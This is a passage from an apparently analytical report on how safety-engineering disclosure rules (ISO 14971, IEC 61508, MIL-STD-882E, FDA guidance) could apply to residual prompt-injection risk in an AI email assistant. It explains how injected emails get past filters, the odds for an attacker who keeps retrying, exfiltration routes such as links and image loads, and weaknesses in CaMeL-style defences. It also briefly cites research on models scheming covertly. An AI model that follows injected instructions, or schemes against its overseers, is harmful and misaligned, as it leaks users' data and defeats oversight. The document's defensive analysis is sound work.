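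The inference is weak. Telling patients that a pump can fail silently doesn't make it fail less often, but telling them to check their blood glucose may still help. Johner Institute blames lawyers who failed to distinguish the two kinds of information. The rule also fitted badly with the fifth deviation in the same list, which required manufacturers to apply all three control options unless an additional one did not improve safety. Read literally, the two points required a manufacturer either to write instructions and record that they achieved nothing, or to omit them for that reason, which Section 13.1 of the directive did not allow.

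One practical argument for the ban does not appear in Annex ZA. Warnings are the cheapest control, and a manufacturer that can count them freely as risk reduction can bring almost any risk below the threshold by adding a paragraph to the manual. A flat ban prevents this, but it also removes any reason to find out which instructions work.

In the first edition of its guidance report ISO/TR 24971, ISO (2013) set out to distinguish information for safety, "as a risk control measure", from disclosure of residual risk. Notified bodies, which audit device makers under EU law, then applied this distinction to the dispute. Team-NB's *Consensus Paper for the Interpretation and Application of Annexes Z* (2014) took its definitions of both terms from the report.

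Team-NB concluded that information for safety may count as a control, in which case the manufacturer documents any effect on risk in its file. Disclosure of residual risk cannot count as a control, and a manufacturer making such a disclosure "shall not claim a reduction to the probability of harm". To address the worry about easy warnings, the paper said auditors would ask whether the manufacturer had demonstrated that its information for safety was effective. In the pump example, the manufacturer could therefore claim the factor of two for the instruction to check blood glucose only with evidence that the instruction was effective.

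The paper had limited authority because it was an interim text, for guidance only, and the Commission had not accepted it. Its working group included employees of Philips, Siemens and Roche, which would benefit from being able to credit instructions with reducing risk. But the group also included people from several of the bodies that would have to audit those claims, and the distinction makes sense whoever benefits from it. Whether users read and follow instructions is a separate, empirical question, which is presumably why the auditors wanted evidence.

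### What EU device law requires now

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, largely adopted the same distinction. The third step in section 4 of its Annex I is to provide information for safety (warnings, precautions and contra-indications) and, where appropriate, training. A separate sentence requires manufacturers to inform users of "any residual risks". The Regulation defines reducing risk "as far as possible" as doing so without adversely affecting the balance of benefit and risk, so a manufacturer does not have to add safeguards that would make the device useless.

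The 2019 edition of ISO 14971 fits this arrangement. It kept information for safety as the third risk control option, added training to that option, and clarified that the effectiveness check also covers information. It also merged its requirements on disclosing residual risk into one, which applies only after the manufacturer has judged the overall residual risk acceptable. Manufacturers would find it hard to claim credit for disclosure because they finish the assessment before the duty to disclose arises.

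In December 2021, the European standards body CEN amended ISO's *Medical devices* (2019) for use under the new Regulation. The amendment's general conditions and notes do not repeat the ban on counting information given to users as risk reduction. They restrict which risks a manufacturer may accept more than they govern what it must disclose. The Regulation's definitions prevail over the standard's, and the manufacturer's criteria for acceptable risk must comply with the Regulation, including its requirements to reduce or minimise risks.

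The new duty to disclose is broader than the one in the 1993 directive but less precise. It covers "any" residual risk, with no threshold of significance like the one in ISO 14971, and includes risks for which there is no protective measure. But the old wording about "shortcomings" tied the remaining risk to the control that had failed to remove it. The email assistant's developer could satisfy the newer wording by writing "there is a residual risk of data leakage", but to explain a shortcoming, they would have to mention the filter and what it misses. That explanation would be close to the link between risks and mitigations that Saeri and colleagues recommend for AI reporting.

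The Regulation also makes the two kinds of information hard to tell apart in a manual. Section 23 of Annex I requires manufacturers to present the residual risks they must communicate as limitations, contra-indications, precautions or warnings. A manual may therefore list "can stop without an alarm" and "check your blood glucose" under the same heading. This is probably convenient for patients, but someone auditing the disclosure would have to separate the two.

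### Machinery and the employer's share of the risk

Machinery rules use a similar method, but their treatment of users is more helpful for AI because the buyer of an industrial machine is usually an employer who can add its own safeguards. ISO 12100, the general standard on machinery safety, also puts design first and information for use last. The draft revision keeps information for use in a separate clause after guards and protective devices.

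ISO 12100 distinguishes the risk that remains after the designer's measures from the risk that remains after everyone's measures, including the user's. For example, the maker of a saw might fit a guard and state in the manual that wood dust still escapes. The factory owner then installs an extractor and provides masks. The saw's maker cannot calculate the risk that workers still face after that, because it does not know what the owner will do.

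This resolves a difficulty in applying the 2012 dispute to AI. Johner Institute argues that disclosure is not a control because the user can only decide whether to use the device, as with a warning that an electrical product carries some risk of shock. A patient generally can't redesign a pump. But a company that learns its email filter misses 2% of attacks can block outside addresses, so the disclosure can lead to a control that reduces the risk.

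Credit for the block should still go to the deployer that adds it, and only after it has done so. Otherwise a developer could reduce its stated risk by assuming that every customer would respond sensibly to the disclosure. A standard could adopt the distinction in ISO 12100 by requiring the developer to state separately the risk that remains after its own measures and the risk that would remain if the deployer took specified further steps. The developer would have to do more work to test both configurations, but deployers could then see how much of the risk reduction depends on them.

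The EU's Machinery Regulation is due to replace the Machinery Directive in January 2027. Both retain the 1993 wording that requires manufacturers to inform users of residual risks due to any shortcomings of the protective measures. Manufacturers must also say whether users need particular training or protective equipment. The instructions must separately cover the remaining risks and the measures users should take. Where the circumstances and risks call for it, the new Regulation also requires control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties to create a hazardous situation.

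Machinery law goes further for noise, a familiar residual risk, and requires figures. If the sound level at workstations exceeds 70 decibels, the instructions must state the level. They must also give the uncertainty of the measurement, the measuring method and the machine's operating conditions at the time, since the same machine can be louder in another factory.

An equivalent rule for prompt injection would require disclosure of the attack success rate, its uncertainty, the test method, the number of attempts and the permissions the assistant had. The analogy is limited because noise has an agreed unit and, unlike an attacker, does not adapt to defences. But the noise rule shows that a law can require a measurement taken under stated conditions without implying that the figure applies everywhere.

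### US guidance on security labels and known bugs

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has separate guidance on cybersecurity risks and on software bugs that the manufacturer has decided not to fix, both of which resemble incomplete AI safeguards. The guidance is mostly recommendations, but since March 2023 the law has required manufacturers applying to sell internet-connected devices to submit a plan for handling vulnerabilities and a list of software components.

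In *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices*, FDA recommends labelling that helps users manage security risks, including the network ports the device uses and the protections it needs around it, such as firewalls. Most of this is information for safety, addressed more to hospital security teams than to patients. If a manufacturer transfers a risk to users in this way, FDA advises it to consider testing whether those users can manage it. Office workers whom an AI developer tells to "review the assistant's actions carefully" would probably do poorly in such a test.

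FDA also recommends that manufacturers assess security risks by how easily someone could exploit a weakness, because past data may not show how likely an attack is. This departs from the usual method in ISO 14971, though the standard allows for cases where nobody can estimate the probability. FDA's approach suits prompt injection, because the frequency of past attacks on a product is a poor guide to their frequency once criminals take an interest in it.

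FDA's guidance on known bugs, which it calls unresolved anomalies, is closer to disclosure of residual risk. *Content of Premarket Submissions for Device Software Functions* (2023) asks manufacturers to list each anomaly that remains when they apply to sell a device. For each one, they describe the problem and how it was found, evaluate its effect on safety and effectiveness, and give a risk-based reason for not fixing it.

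This would be a good template for the email filter. The entry would describe the kinds of attack that still succeed, what the assistant can do as a result, and why the developer released it anyway. The developer could list each class of attack that succeeded in testing as a separate entry and state that the list is not exhaustive. This would address the objection, which a developer might also raise under the Cyber Resilience Act, that prompt injection is not a specific defect.

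The anomaly list's main limitation is that it is submitted to a regulator, and most AI products have no equivalent regulator. The email assistant's deployer would need at least a summary of the list. Manufacturers might write more guardedly for customers, since a candid account of a known defect could become evidence in court.

### Machine learning devices and the exclusion of language models

Standards writers have begun to adapt the medical device approach to AI, but not yet to the kind of AI in the email assistant. In June, ISO (2026) published ISO/TS 24971-2, which gives guidance on applying ISO 14971 to devices that use machine learning but excludes those that use large language models or generative AI. An earlier draft, ISO's *Medical devices*, had no such exclusion in its scope in August 2025. The exclusion appears in the draft that went to a vote in February 2026, which the Slovenian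 standards institute published as SIST's *Medical devices* (2026).

The February draft has a clause on disclosing significant residual risks. It also uses a definition of transparency from a general AI standard, adding "residual risks" to the examples of information that a manufacturer might share. According to a note to the definition, disclosing some aspects of a system inappropriately can violate security, privacy or confidentiality requirements. A precise account of what a filter misses may help someone get past it, whereas more detail about a fault in an ordinary device rarely makes the fault more likely.

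NSF's *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026), a review of the published specification, calls the exclusion of language models "conceptually leaky". Language models are machine learning models, and some devices use them for restricted tasks such as sorting cases into fixed categories. NSF also finds that the guidance identifies what manufacturers should worry about but rarely explains how to measure it. It attributes some of the gaps to an assumption that the model has a limited range of outputs, a definable right answer and inputs that do not vary much. That assumption does not hold for an assistant that reads arbitrary email and composes replies.

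The exclusion applies only to the new guidance. A hospital assistant that uses a language model and qualifies as a medical device can still come under ISO 14971 itself, including the duty to disclose significant residual risks. Without specific guidance, its manufacturer would have to work out which residual risks from prompt injection are significant. Work on revising the general guidance report, ISO/TR 24971, began in July 2026, according to *Medical devices* by the German standards body DIN.

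## Functional safety standards that state a failure rate and its conditions

Under ISO 14971, a device manufacturer can disclose a residual risk in words alone. Functional safety engineers also expect a failure rate and the conditions under which it holds. In a chemical plant, a shutdown valve that sticks once in 200 attempts may be a good product, but the plant's designers need to know that rate to decide whether to add another safeguard.

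Functional safety concerns active systems, which detect a dangerous situation and respond to it. In the university lecture notes *Functional Safety*, Lundteigen (2026) contrasts these with passive measures such as dikes and the physical separation of hazardous equipment. By this distinction, the email filter is an active system and the block on outside addresses is closer to a passive measure.

The main standard is IEC 61508, which the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) first published in 1998 and last revised in 2010. It is the basis for standards in several industries, including process plants, cars and railways.

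### From failure on demand to risk reduction

IEC 61508 applies its targets to a safety function, which is one complete protective job, such as detecting high pressure in a reactor with a sensor and having a controller close a valve. Designers work out how much they need to reduce the risk, then assign the function one of four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with a numerical target range.

| Level | Average probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction factor | Dangerous failures per hour |
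|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The probability of failure on demand is the chance that the function fails when needed. The risk reduction factor is its reciprocal. Designers use this probability for functions they expect to need less than once a year. For functions that act more often or continuously, they use the last column.

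Suppose a shutdown valve develops a dangerous fault once in ten years of use. Its built-in diagnostics catch 90% of these faults, and staff repair them at once. This 90% is the diagnostic coverage, which Microchip's *Abbreviations and Definitions* defines as the proportion of a hardware element's failure rate that its safety mechanisms detect or control. The diagnostics miss the other 10%, so a hidden fault arises once in 100 years of use.

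If the plant's staff test the valve fully once a year, a hidden fault lasts six months on average before they find it. The valve is therefore out of action for about half a year in every 100 years. Its average probability of failure on demand is 0.5%, which is in the SIL 2 band and gives a risk reduction factor of 200. If the pressure rises dangerously once every five years, the valve reduces the accident rate from one every five years to about one every 1,000 years.

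The one in 200 probability depends on yearly testing. If the owner tests every two years instead, hidden faults last twice as long, the probability doubles to one in 100, and the accident happens about once every 500 years. The same valve then meets only SIL 1. A supplier who gave the probability without the test interval would be making an incomplete claim.

If the owner can tolerate the accident only once in 5,000 years, the owner could add a relief valve that fails at most one time in five. Multiplying the two probabilities is valid only if the layers are independent. Rausand's *System Reliability Theory* allows designers to treat them as independent only where they can demonstrate that no common cause could disable both.

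The last column applies to the email filter because 1,000 malicious emails arrive in a year. The filter misses 2% of them, and 20 misses a year is about 0.002 an hour, over 200 times the upper limit for SIL 1. To get under that limit, it would have to miss fewer than one malicious email in about 11,000. Judged by its risk reduction factor of 50 instead, the filter would seem to fall in the SIL 1 band. A company might reasonably tolerate more payroll leaks than reactor explosions, so nobody should treat SIL 1 as the right target for an office assistant. But a deployer cannot judge a miss rate without estimating how many attacks will arrive.

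Lundteigen explains that an optimistic failure rate can make a design look safer than it is, so the usual route to compliance with IEC 61508 also sets a minimum amount of redundancy. The minimum is stricter for components whose failure modes are not all well known. If fewer than 60% of such a component's failures are either safe or detected, a designer following that route may not use it without a backup, whatever its calculated failure rate. A filter built on a language model would presumably fall into this stricter class.

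### What the supplier's safety manual must contain

The company that makes a valve rarely designs the plant that uses it. According to the 61508 Association's *Functional Safety Certificates and Safety Manuals* (2022), guidance from an industry group, the manufacturer knows how the component fails, while the integrator, who builds it into a larger system, knows the hazards, the operating conditions and what maintenance is realistic. Knowledge is divided in much the same way between an AI developer and a deployer.

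Manufacturers use a safety manual to pass on what they know about a component. The hardware part of the standard, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), has a mandatory annex on these manuals. According to the 61508 Association, a hardware manual must describe each way the component's output can fail, estimate how often each failure occurs, and state whether the diagnostics detect it. It must give similar information about failures of the diagnostics themselves. The Association's checklist adds the conditions and restrictions on use, the required tests and the longest interval between them, the service life, and any functions that nobody should rely on for safety.

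The manufacturer describes outputs because it often cannot know which failures are dangerous. For example, a valve that jams shut is safe on a gas line but dangerous on a cooling line. The manual must also cover the different ways to configure a product, since some arrangements of the same parts may not qualify for any safety integrity level.

The manufacturer must also support the manual's claims with evidence and make the information available to anyone who may want to use the component in a safety function. These two duties make the manual stronger than the disclosures in most of the instruments covered so far. A medical device manufacturer, by contrast, can keep its test results in an internal file. Specifications built on IEC 61508 can set more exact requirements. The OPC Foundation's *Safety manual*, part of a specification for safety communication between machines, requires suppliers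 to include the failure figure for each logical connection of the safety function.

The 61508 Association warns that engineers can predict equipment failure rates only to within an order of magnitude, and that quoting two or three decimal places can mislead. It recommends looking for a range that covers all permitted operating conditions, preferably with the worst case in mind. An AI developer who reports that a filter stops "98.37%" of attacks would be going against this advice, even if the arithmetic is correct.

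Many suppliers also advertise a certificate. IEC 61508 does not require one, and a certificate may give only the best-case figure for one configuration. The Association holds that a product with a certificate but no safety manual does not comply with the standard. A headline attack success rate in an AI company's launch announcement has much the same weakness as a certificate alone.

For the email filter, the equivalent of a safety manual might read like this:

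- **Failure:** the filter passes a malicious email as harmless.
- **Rate:** between 1% and 5% of the attacks in a named test, with one attempt per attack.
- **Detection:** nothing alerts the deployer to a miss.
- **Conditions:** English text only, with attachments switched off.
- **Restriction:** do not rely on the filter alone if the assistant can write to outside addresses.

All the figures and conditions here are invented. Those five lines would be more useful to a deployer than most of what the AI rules now require developers to disclose.

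### Why software gets no failure rate

There is an awkward gap in this precedent. IEC 61508 requires failure rates for hardware but not for software, and the filter is software.

Valves of the same design corrode and fail at different times, so engineers can count the failures and treat them as random. Engineers call a programming error a systematic fault because it is present in every copy of the software from the first day and causes a failure whenever the inputs that trigger it occur. How often those inputs occur differs between customers, so the supplier has no single failure rate to report.

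IEC 61508 instead requires a disciplined way of working that gets stricter as the safety integrity level (SIL) rises. Lundteigen describes tables that grade each technique for each level. Programming languages with strict checks on data types are "highly recommended" at every level, while automated checking of error-prone parts of a language becomes highly recommended only at SIL 3. A developer who skips a highly recommended technique has to explain why. The CASS Scheme Association's *CASS-508-SW* (2023), a checklist for assessors, lists 45 things to examine in safety software. Its headings include specification, design, modification and verification, but not failure rate.

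The aim is to make systematic faults rare enough to be negligible compared with the target failure rate for the level. This assurance is indirect, because an assessor can confirm that the developer followed the process without measuring how many faults remain.

The safety manual for software covers matters such as interfaces, installation and compatibility, as well as the safe state the software reverts to in certain failures. The 61508 Association considers it essential that the manual also list the assumptions the developers made, because they cannot design for every possible use.

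The filter's misses look more like software faults than like hardware failures such as corroded valves. If a wording gets past the filter at one company, it will probably get past the same version at every other company, and an attacker can reuse it. The 2% is a test result, not the rate at which the filter randomly breaks down. Citing IEC 61508 as a precedent for publishing a filter's miss rate therefore applies the hardware rules to something that behaves like software. The duty to state assumptions and limits on use is a better precedent because it covers both hardware and software.

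IEC 61508 lets manufacturers of some components rely on records of past use. Lundteigen reports that the certification company Exida suggests 30 million hours of operation across at least ten applications, which would take 1,000 devices about 3.4 years. A popular AI assistant could pass that total in days, but Lundteigen also notes that an upgrade can invalidate the earlier record, and AI developers change their models often. The record would also be incomplete, because users may never notice that an email has steered their assistant.

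### Assumptions, unknown hazards and a named signatory

Three related standards deal with parts of the problem that a failure rate leaves out.

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, has a method for components that a supplier develops before it knows which car they will go into. The supplier writes down its assumptions about the vehicle, including how the component will be used and which safety requirements it will have to meet. The supplier of a braking chip, for instance, might assume that a separate circuit will cut the power within 50 milliseconds if the chip stops responding. The carmaker then checks each assumption against the car's design. If one does not hold, the two companies have to assess the effect and may need to change the component or the car.

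For the email assistant, an assumption of use might be that no mailbox it reads contains payroll data, or that a person approves every message to an outside address. The deployer would have to confirm that the assumption holds before relying on the developer's test results. An assumption like this is more demanding than a general warning to "use with care", because the deployer can check it and find that it is false.

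ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken. For example, a car's camera can work as designed and still fail to recognise a pedestrian in an unusual costume. The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Developers reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios and use methods such as road trials and varied simulations to search for unknown ones. Before release, they must argue that the risk from both groups is acceptably low, and they keep watching for new scenarios afterwards.

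Nobody can list unknown hazards, but testing can put a likely upper limit on how common they are. If a filter stops all of 3,000 independent test attacks, a tester can be about 95% confident that it misses fewer than one in 1,000 attacks of that kind. This result holds only if the test attacks resemble the real ones, and an attacker can choose to send something different. ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats from its scope, so it applies to prompt injection only by analogy. A developer could still borrow the idea of disclosing how hard it looked for unknown attacks, along with how the filter performed against known ones.

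MIL-STD-882E, the US Department of Defense's standard on system safety, specifies who must accept the risk that remains after mitigation. Engineers rate each hazard by severity and probability, which together give a risk level of high, serious, medium or low. Under the department's rules, a programme manager can accept a medium or low risk, but a more senior executive must decide whether to accept a serious risk, and the top acquisition official of the service concerned must decide on a high risk. A representative of the system's users must formally agree before anyone accepts a serious or high risk.

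AI standards could easily copy this. Under Article 9 of the AI Act, the provider judges whether its own residual risk is acceptable, and the deployer's only say is whether to buy. A rule modelled on MIL-STD-882E would require a named person at the developer to sign to accept the risk from the filter's misses. If a miss could expose the payroll file, someone at the deploying company would have to sign too. The signatures would make it harder for anyone to claim later that someone else had accepted the risk, though they would not improve the filter.

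Because software failure probabilities are so hard to establish, the military standard bases the required care in development and testing on how severe a failure could be and how much control the software has. An assistant that sends messages by itself would need more rigorous development and testing than one that only drafts them for a person. This gives developers a reason to reduce the software's authority, without anyone having to estimate how often it will fail.

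### Applying the method to AI

Several researchers want AI developers to adopt these habits. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) adapts a technique that engineers used in the Apollo programme and later in nuclear power. In a nuclear plant, assessors trace the sequences of events that could damage the reactor core and estimate the probability of each, which shows where an extra safeguard would help most.

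In the AI version, an assessor goes through aspects of the system, such as what it can do, what it knows and what it has access to. For each one, they trace a path to a possible harm, place its likelihood and severity in broad bands, and record the evidence and assumptions behind the choice. A workbook then combines the estimates into a "report card". For the email assistant, one path would run from a malicious email through the filter, the model's response and the permission to send, to the leaked file. Writing this path down would show the deployer which steps the developer had tested and which it had guessed.

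In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer criticize leading AI companies for not quantifying risk in this way. They reviewed the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and found that none had a process for estimating the probability of harm before and after mitigation, or quantified the residual risk the company would accept. They published the essay through the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for warning that superintelligent AI would probably be catastrophic, but they speak only for themselves.

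They want each company to publish and explain figures for the estimated total risk, the reliability of its safeguards, the likely rates of false alarms and missed dangers in its tests, and the residual risk it will accept. If publishing these is too much to ask, they would accept disclosure in closed sessions with auditors and regulators who have the power to stop dangerous work.

The complaint describes those documents fairly, but the newest dates from March 2025, and OpenAI has since replaced the 2023 version they reviewed. They also suspect that companies omit the numbers because honest ones would look reckless. That may be true, but a company that did not know the numbers would also omit them. Their main concern is human extinction, and any estimate of that risk would rest almost entirely on judgement. Estimating how often a filter misses a malicious email is much easier.

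In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) draw on safety engineering to discuss safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The UK nuclear industry has used them since 1965. Feakins and colleagues object that AI researchers tend to write the argument only after a model has passed its tests, when it should follow the system from early design until retirement. They point out that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions its engineers made throughout development, not merely because it did not fail in testing.

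They hold that residual-risk analysis is feasible for the most advanced AI systems. The procedure resembles the one in ISO 14971, with a "risk owner" who either accepts the remaining risk or pays for more work to reduce it. For example, they cite research in which a training method cut the rate of scheming (a model covertly pursuing its own aims) from over 10% to under 1%. The developer could then accept the remaining scheming as residual risk.

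Their fuller example, about a model that might help someone make chemical or biological weapons, is less convincing. The developer trains the model to refuse, finds the training imperfect, and adds a second kind of training. At the end, the owner accepts the risk that the first step makes the model sycophantic, meaning that it flatters its users. Feakins and colleagues never estimate how many dangerous requests would still succeed. The example shows that a developer can document its decisions in order, which is worth doing, but not that it can state how much of the original risk remains.

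Feakins and colleagues also compare safety integrity levels with the levels in AI companies' frameworks. The comparison is loose, because a safety integrity level specifies how reliably a safeguard must work, whereas the company levels mostly determine which safeguards a model needs once it can do certain dangerous things. They suggest developing industry standards for the hazards behind the company levels, while acknowledging that engineers have long had reservations about safety integrity levels.

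### The objection that nobody can estimate the probabilities

An AI company could reply that it leaves out the numbers because nobody can calculate them yet. The proponents concede much of this. Wisakanto and colleagues explain that an engineer can divide a power grid into generators, transformers and breakers, look up the failure rate of each and combine them, but nobody can divide a large neural network that way. Its behaviour also changes with retraining and new releases, and it may fail in ways its designers did not foresee. The researchers compare the task to modelling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while running. Feakins and colleagues also expect many quantitative methods from safety engineering to struggle with advanced AI.

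IEC 61508 itself partly supports the objection. Lundteigen reads the 2010 edition as not permitting AI in safety functions. That edition calls for safety software to be correctly specified, simple and predictable, among other properties. A trained model has no full specification, because its training data define much of what it does. Engineers also cannot review it line by line.

Wisakanto and colleagues reply that an assessor does not need a precise probability and can instead choose a band, typically a factor of ten wide, and give written reasons for the choice. Functional safety engineers already work at about this precision, as the 61508 Association's warning about decimal places shows. A company that learns its chance of a payroll leak is between 1% and 10% a year can decide to restrict the assistant. If the developer can honestly give only a band from 0.01% to 10%, the company at least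 learns that the developer does not know the risk, which a vague assurance would have hidden.

This reply answers the complaint about precision better than the one about evidence. A valve's band comes from records of similar valves in similar plants. An AI assessor with no such records must rely on judgement, and may choose a narrow band that is wrong by a factor of 1,000. A bad number can also do more harm than no number, since a deployer may multiply it by other numbers and trust the result.

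Both sides are partly right because they are often discussing different probabilities. A developer that has tested a filter against a fixed set of attacks has little excuse for not reporting the result. It can give at best a rough range for the chance that a given company will suffer a leak next year, and any range for a catastrophe with no precedent is mostly opinion. A disclosure standard could reasonably require the test result and ask for the leak estimate with its assumptions. It could also let developers write "not estimable" where that is true, provided they describe the possible consequences, as ISO 14971 requires in such cases.

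### Functional safety standards for AI

Standards bodies are now trying to bring AI into functional safety, beginning with a technical report that gives guidance but sets no requirements. *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC TR 5469, 2024) distinguishes three situations: AI used inside a safety function, a safety function without AI that protects against AI-controlled equipment, and AI used to design safety functions.

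A new series, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will turn this guidance into requirements. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a German project notice for the first part, lists the same three situations and specifies that engineers should use that part with existing functional safety standards. The third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, contains worked applications and was still a committee draft when comments closed in April 2026.

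Carmakers can already use ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO, 2024), which covers the evidence developers need to argue that the whole system is safe. The first edition, published in December 2024, also addresses how to apply ISO 26262 to AI systems. It is a "publicly available specification", which ISO can issue faster and with less agreement than a full standard.

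The three situations fit the email assistant well, although none of these documents is about office software. The filter is AI inside a protective function, and the requirements for that situation are still in draft. The block on outside addresses is ordinary code that protects against an AI system, so its developer could apply the software methods of IEC 61508 to it today.

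## The case for crediting only controls that limit the damage

Functional safety engineers can rely on a valve's failure rate because nobody is trying to make the valve stick, but people who send malicious emails can keep trying until the filter fails. Some security specialists conclude that a control that works most of the time deserves little or no credit against an adversary. A standard built on this view would require the developer to assume that an attacker has fully misled the model, and to state the worst thing that could then happen. The block on outside addresses would make that worst case less severe, but the 98% filter would not change it.

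### The NCSC's argument

The NCSC's version of the argument starts with an older security flaw, the "confused deputy", in which an attacker with few privileges gets a more privileged program to act for them. For example, someone without access to the payroll file might get a backup program to copy it. Engineers can fix the ordinary kind, for example by making the program check who made the request. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies because a model that does not separate instructions from data cannot reliably check whose instruction it is following.

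If so, prompt injection will remain a residual risk that no product or appliance can remove, and the people responsible for the risk need to know this. The severity depends on what the model can operate. David C puts the worst case at whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the same tools. For the email assistant, that means a stranger using its search and send functions.

David C therefore advises designers to concentrate on safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do, rather than only trying to keep malicious text away from the model. Buyers should be wary of products that claim to "stop" prompt injection, and look for suppliers who understand how their products reduce it. If a system's security cannot tolerate the remaining risk, the system may be a poor use of a language model. A company that could not survive a single payroll leak should not give its payroll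 file to an assistant that reads email from strangers, however good the filter is.

The same post also recommends techniques that make attacks harder, and advises logging failed tool calls, since an attacker will probably need several tries to refine an attack. It is a blog post for security professionals and does not propose what developers should disclose. Without further argument, its advice to concentrate on controls that limit the damage does not justify crediting only those controls and giving filters no credit.

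### Why 99% could be a failing grade

Willison (2025), the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", argues in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that "in application security 99% is a failing grade", because attackers look for the 1% that gets through. If the standard defences against SQL injection failed 1% of the time, attackers would break into websites almost immediately.

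If each malicious email has an independent 2% chance of getting past the 98% filter, an attacker has an even chance of at least one success after about 35 emails. Halving the miss rate would be a real engineering achievement, but it would only raise that number to about 69.

Vendors' own repairs also support this approach. Willison's newsletter *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (simonw, 2025) lists more than a dozen AI products in which researchers had demonstrated data theft through prompt injection. The vendors fixed nearly all of these flaws promptly, usually by adding what this report calls a bounding control, which closed the route through which the data left.

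The "trifecta" of the title is access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. An agent with all three, such as the email assistant, can leak data, and removing any one of them limits that harm. The newsletter also warns that the ways to communicate are almost limitless, since loading an image or offering the user a link can carry data out. Blocking outside addresses therefore limits the damage less than it appears to, and a developer who claims it as a limit should have to list the other ways data could get out and say whether they are blocked.

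A worst-outcome statement for the email assistant as sold might read, "If an attacker fully misleads the assistant, it can read any message in the mailbox and send it to anyone." Once the deployer blocks every route for sending data outside the company, the statement becomes, "It can read any message and send it to any employee, but cannot send anything outside the company." The statement stays true until someone changes the assistant's permissions or connections, whereas a miss rate can go out of date as soon as attackers learn something new.

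A developer can test whether a control limits the damage without guessing how skilled the attacker will be. *Bounded Agents* (2026) describes an evaluation in which testers insert the malicious action directly, as if an attacker had already deceived the model, and check whether the surrounding software blocks it.

### Designs that assume the model will be fooled

Blocking one function is the simplest kind of bounding control. Researchers have also designed whole agents on the assumption that prompt injections will succeed. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) start from the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any consequential action. They doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees with the current class of models, so they ask which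 narrower agents can, and describe six designs.

| Pattern | How it works | What injected text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results | Very little, but the agent cannot read email at all |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads anything untrusted | Change what goes into a planned action, such as the text of a message |
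| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Make that one answer wrong |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, while another reads untrusted text and stores values that the planner never sees | Make a stored value wrong |
| Code-then-execute | The planner writes a complete program, which ordinary software then runs | Change the content that the program handles |
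| Context-minimisation | The system deletes the user's request before the model writes its reply | Influence the reply from inside retrieved data, though not from the request |

The attacks that each design still allows are often tolerable. In the map-reduce example, an agent looks for this month's invoices and sends them to the accounts department. An attacker who plants a malicious file can only get it marked as an invoice, and could achieve the same by sending a fake invoice.

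CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, is the best-known design of the code-then-execute kind. Willison illustrates it with a user who asks the assistant to find Bob's address in the last email and send Bob a reminder about tomorrow's meeting:

1. A planning model, which sees only the user's request, writes a short program: fetch the last email, extract Bob's address, send the reminder.
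2. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns an address.
3. An interpreter made of ordinary software runs the program and records that the address came from an email, so it is untrusted.
4. Before sending, the interpreter checks a policy. If the address is one the user already trusts, the message goes. If not, the assistant can ask the user.

Willison proposed the split between two models in 2023 and credits the CaMeL researchers with finding its flaw. With only the first two steps, an attacker's email could make the quarantined model return the wrong address, and the program would send the message there. The last two steps address this problem. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, an injection in CaMeL cannot pass instructions back to the planner and can only alter a value, and the policies exist to check those values.

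In a CaMeL-style design, the policies matter more for some attacks than for others. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, sorted 144 pairings of a banking task with an attack. In 97 of them, the attack needed an action that would never appear in the plan for the user's task, so separating the planner from the data was generally enough. In the other 47, the plan already contained an action the attacker could use, so the policies matter. A developer who discloses "we use a CaMeL-style design" without saying whether the policies are switched on leaves out important information.

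### What the guarantee depends on

These designs offer a guarantee that filters cannot. According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), they allow an action only if it satisfies the policy, whatever an attacker has persuaded the model to do. The paper limits this guarantee to cases where the data is labelled correctly, the policies are correct, and the user, the planning model and the tools are all trustworthy. It does not cover an attacker who can tamper with a tool's description.

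Someone also has to write the security policies and keep them up to date. The CaMeL researchers concede that this is a burden, and Willison, after two decades in application security, is nervous about any design that requires ordinary users to think about such policies.

The software that tracks where data came from must also work correctly. Garby and colleagues found flaws in CaMeL's tracking that could leak secrets, and built an alternative whose tracking they proved sound with a proof checker. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) shows that protecting each agent separately does not protect a system in which agents hand work to one another, and proposes a protocol that restores the protection.

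A disclosure could list these conditions as assumptions of use, as ISO 26262 does for car components. An entry might read, "Bounded, provided that every file from outside the company is labelled untrusted."

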